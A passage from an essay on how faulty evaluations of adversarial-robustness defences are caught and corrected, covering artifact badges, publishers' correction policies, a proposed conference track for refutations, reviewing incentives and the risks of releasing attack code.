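None of these checks is designed to find a faulty evaluation. An artifact committee checks whether the code gives the published numbers, and buggy code usually does. In the two-pixel example, PGD with a minus sign where there should be a plus gives the same false robustness every time. RepNoise's original evaluation was repeatable because shuffling was off, which also hid the attacks that worked. The "Reproduced" badge is good evidence that the authors reported their results honestly and that the code is theirs, but it is little evidence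 that the defence is robust.

The badge also has a weakness specific to robustness claims. If an experiment takes too long, IEEE S&P lets authors propose a smaller version and explain why it is still meaningful. Testing fewer images only adds statistical uncertainty. Using fewer attack steps, fewer restarts or less averaging weakens the attack, so the defence will look at least as good as the paper reported. A committee without an expert on attacks might accept either kind of reduction.

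Public code still helps, because someone with more time or knowledge can examine it later. But it has to run, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues could run only 22% of the defences they collected for AutoAdvExBench. Much of that code was several years old, so the figure partly reflects age rather than carelessness at release. The figure also covers only one field, and code that runs may not reproduce the published result. A permanent archive keeps the files available, but they may stop working unless researchers also preserve the software they depend on.

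### How a correction reaches readers

People who find a mistake usually write to the authors first. The authors can then point out any misunderstanding, and the exchange can lead to a joint correction, like the one Dhillon and Carlini published on stochastic activation pruning. It can also fail to resolve the matter, as happened with weeks of emails about Sabre. The finder may then post a public issue next to the code, where the next user is likely to see it. Readers of the paper probably won't see it, and the code's owners don't have to act on it.

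Authors who accept a mistake can most easily correct a preprint, because preprint servers let them add a new version and keep the old ones. TAR's designers described their two faults in a new version. The conference's copy is harder to change. NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short time after the conference. ICLR lets authors revise during a two-week public discussion and again for the final version, but otherwise submissions "cannot be deleted or modified". Anyone who signs their name may comment during the discussion, but it ends before the conference decides which papers to accept, and many bugs are found much later.

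*IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (Haroz, 2020) describes how hard it can be to fix even a trivial error. After Haroz and a co-author published a conference paper on the validity of research, a colleague noticed a sloppy statement about false positives and a set of misplaced decimal points. They immediately corrected their own online copy and asked IEEE, the publisher, to correct the official one. Several months later, IEEE replied that conference papers are a "snapshot" of what the organisers distributed at the time, and that it does not correct their text.

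IEEE suggested that they publish the correction in a new paper. But its rules required a new version to contain substantial additional technical material, and the correction changed only a few words. Retraction was no easier, because IEEE removed papers only in rare cases such as fraud or duplicate publication. Commenters on the account pointed out that IEEE does publish corrections to its journals, and that one database listed more than 7,000 IEEE retractions, mostly of conference papers and mostly with little explanation.

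IEEE may have changed its rules since 2020. Its *Post-Publication Policies* describe a procedure for correcting details such as a missing author name in the records of conference papers, but IEEE already allowed this in 2020. If the old rule against changing the text still applied in 2024, Diallo and Patras could not have corrected the official version of the Sabre paper. ACM (2018), the other large computing publisher, by contrast has a policy of explaining each change to a published work and keeping both the original and the corrected version available.

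### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences need a regular place for corrections. They point out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove flawed papers, no way to attach corrections to them, and no power to make authors withdraw them. Critics have to rely on blog posts and social media, where the outcome can depend on who has more followers, while the original paper keeps the authority of peer review.

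They give several examples of corrections that few people saw. A new optimiser, a method for training networks, seemed better than the standard one because its designers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who discovered this described it only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. A published reply to a well-known 2019 paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people cite an influential paper for many reasons and a short reply for only one.

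Their remedy is a "Refutations and Critiques" track at conferences such as NeurIPS, with its own reviewing standards. Reviewers would check that the criticised authors know about the objections and have had a chance to respond. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. A critique would have to be rigorous and constructive, address a substantial issue, and be significant, with significance depending partly on how influential the criticised paper is. The track could also take critiques of papers whose results reproduce perfectly but do not support the conclusion. This would cover most of the faulty evaluations described so far, since they would pass a check for reproducibility alone.

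Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that conferences already publish important critiques in their main programmes. They agree, but say that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work and occasionally have ties to it. The history of broken defences supports both sides, since leading conferences have published attacks on many defences at once, but breaking a single defence earns little credit.

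Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposal relies on the reviewing standards to prevent this, but nobody can know whether that would work without trying it. The proposal suggests starting with a pilot.

The last objection is that a refutation may itself be wrong. Their example is the first version of the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. They write that the attackers discovered the errors themselves, but one of the defence's designers found the mistake in the perturbation budget. The case therefore supports their proposal to include the criticised authors in the review. The corrected attack still broke the defence, so the case does not show sound research being discredited.

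The proposal has other problems. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences have too few qualified reviewers, with over 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. A refutation track would need the same reviewers, and judging a dispute about code takes longer than judging an ordinary paper. The significance rule would also exclude many cases where nobody has an incentive to act. A one-line bug in a little-known defence might not qualify, while the same bug in a famous one would probably be found anyway. Finally, at least one of them wrote the critique in three of the proposal's five main examples of disputed research. They say openly that they rely partly on personal experience, but examples chosen this way are a poor guide to how often published papers are wrong.

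Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025. No conference appears to have created a track of that name. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published results and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both failed and successful attempts to reproduce a result.

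The new track is narrower than the proposal. A paper's central question must be reproducibility, and the work it studies must have appeared in a leading machine-learning conference or journal in 2025 or later. That rules out Sabre and nearly all the other defences in the preceding sections. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each paper. The papers belong to the journal's proceedings, but their authors are due to present them at the NeurIPS meeting in Sydney from 6 to 13 December 2026. NeurIPS also has a "Negative Results" category in its main programme and expects the standard for acceptance to be high. USENIX Security, by contrast, will take no replication papers in 2027.

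### Who pays for checking

Preparing code for release takes authors time, and checking it takes other people's time. IEEE S&P's artifact committee for 2027 already lists more than 80 members, and at least two of them review each artifact. Machine-learning conferences are much larger and usually give reviewers only a few weeks, which is one reason they leave code optional. AI agents that can install old code and run standard attacks may reduce this work, at least for routine checks.

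Re-evaluation brings little reward. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, which announced the reproducibility track, acknowledges that such studies do badly by the usual standard of novelty because they offer no new method or record score. Over eight editions, the organisers have tried to improve the incentive by adding journal publication, poster sessions and, in 2025, a dedicated conference. Critics also lose goodwill. Carlini, who had broken more than 30 published defences by 2024, wrote that he did not expect to make friends by criticising Sabre and felt bad about singling out volunteer reviewers. Researchers at the start of their careers have more to lose. ICLR requires outside critics to sign their comments, which protects authors from anonymous attacks but may also silence people who will later need those authors as reviewers or employers.

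Published attack code can help people who want to do harm, and how much this matters depends on whether anyone relies on the defence. Most of the image defences described here protected only research models, so withholding an attack on them would protect almost nobody. An attack on Glaze or on a language model's safeguards, however, may harm artists and the public. USENIX lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not making an artifact public, and in 2026 it recommended archives that let authors decide who may download sensitive files. IEEE S&P accepts a delayed release but will not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never be public. Restricted access lets a few reviewers check the work, but outsiders who looked at the code after publication found most of the bugs described above.

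### Which rules have evidence behind them

The case for releasing code and weights is strong, because many of the errors would have been very hard to find without them. The evidence for the 2019 checklist is similar but weaker. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have exposed the flaw. But they also warn that a useless defence could satisfy the whole list, and that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item. Nobody has shown that researchers who follow the list make fewer mistakes.

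There is even less evidence for the rules that conferences have adopted. Mandatory code release, badges, checklists and reproducibility statements are all reasonable, but USENIX, IEEE S&P, NeurIPS and ICLR present them as good practice, without measurements of how many wrong results they prevent. The refutation track is still only a proposal.

Measuring the effect of mandatory release would be hard, because published code makes errors easier to find. Suppose that half of all defences have a faulty evaluation, whether or not their code is public, and that outsiders find 60% of the faults when they have the code and 10% when they don't. Then 30% of the defences with public code will have a known fault, compared with 5% of the others. Someone who counted only known faults would wrongly conclude that releasing code makes a faulty evaluation six times as likely.

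For a fair comparison, researchers would have to examine both groups equally closely. For example, they could draw a random sample of defence papers from before and after USENIX Security changed its policy in 2025, obtain the code privately where it was not public, and give every defence the same amount of expert attention. Some authors would refuse to share their code or would have lost it, and the researchers would have to count those papers separately instead of assuming that their results were sound.
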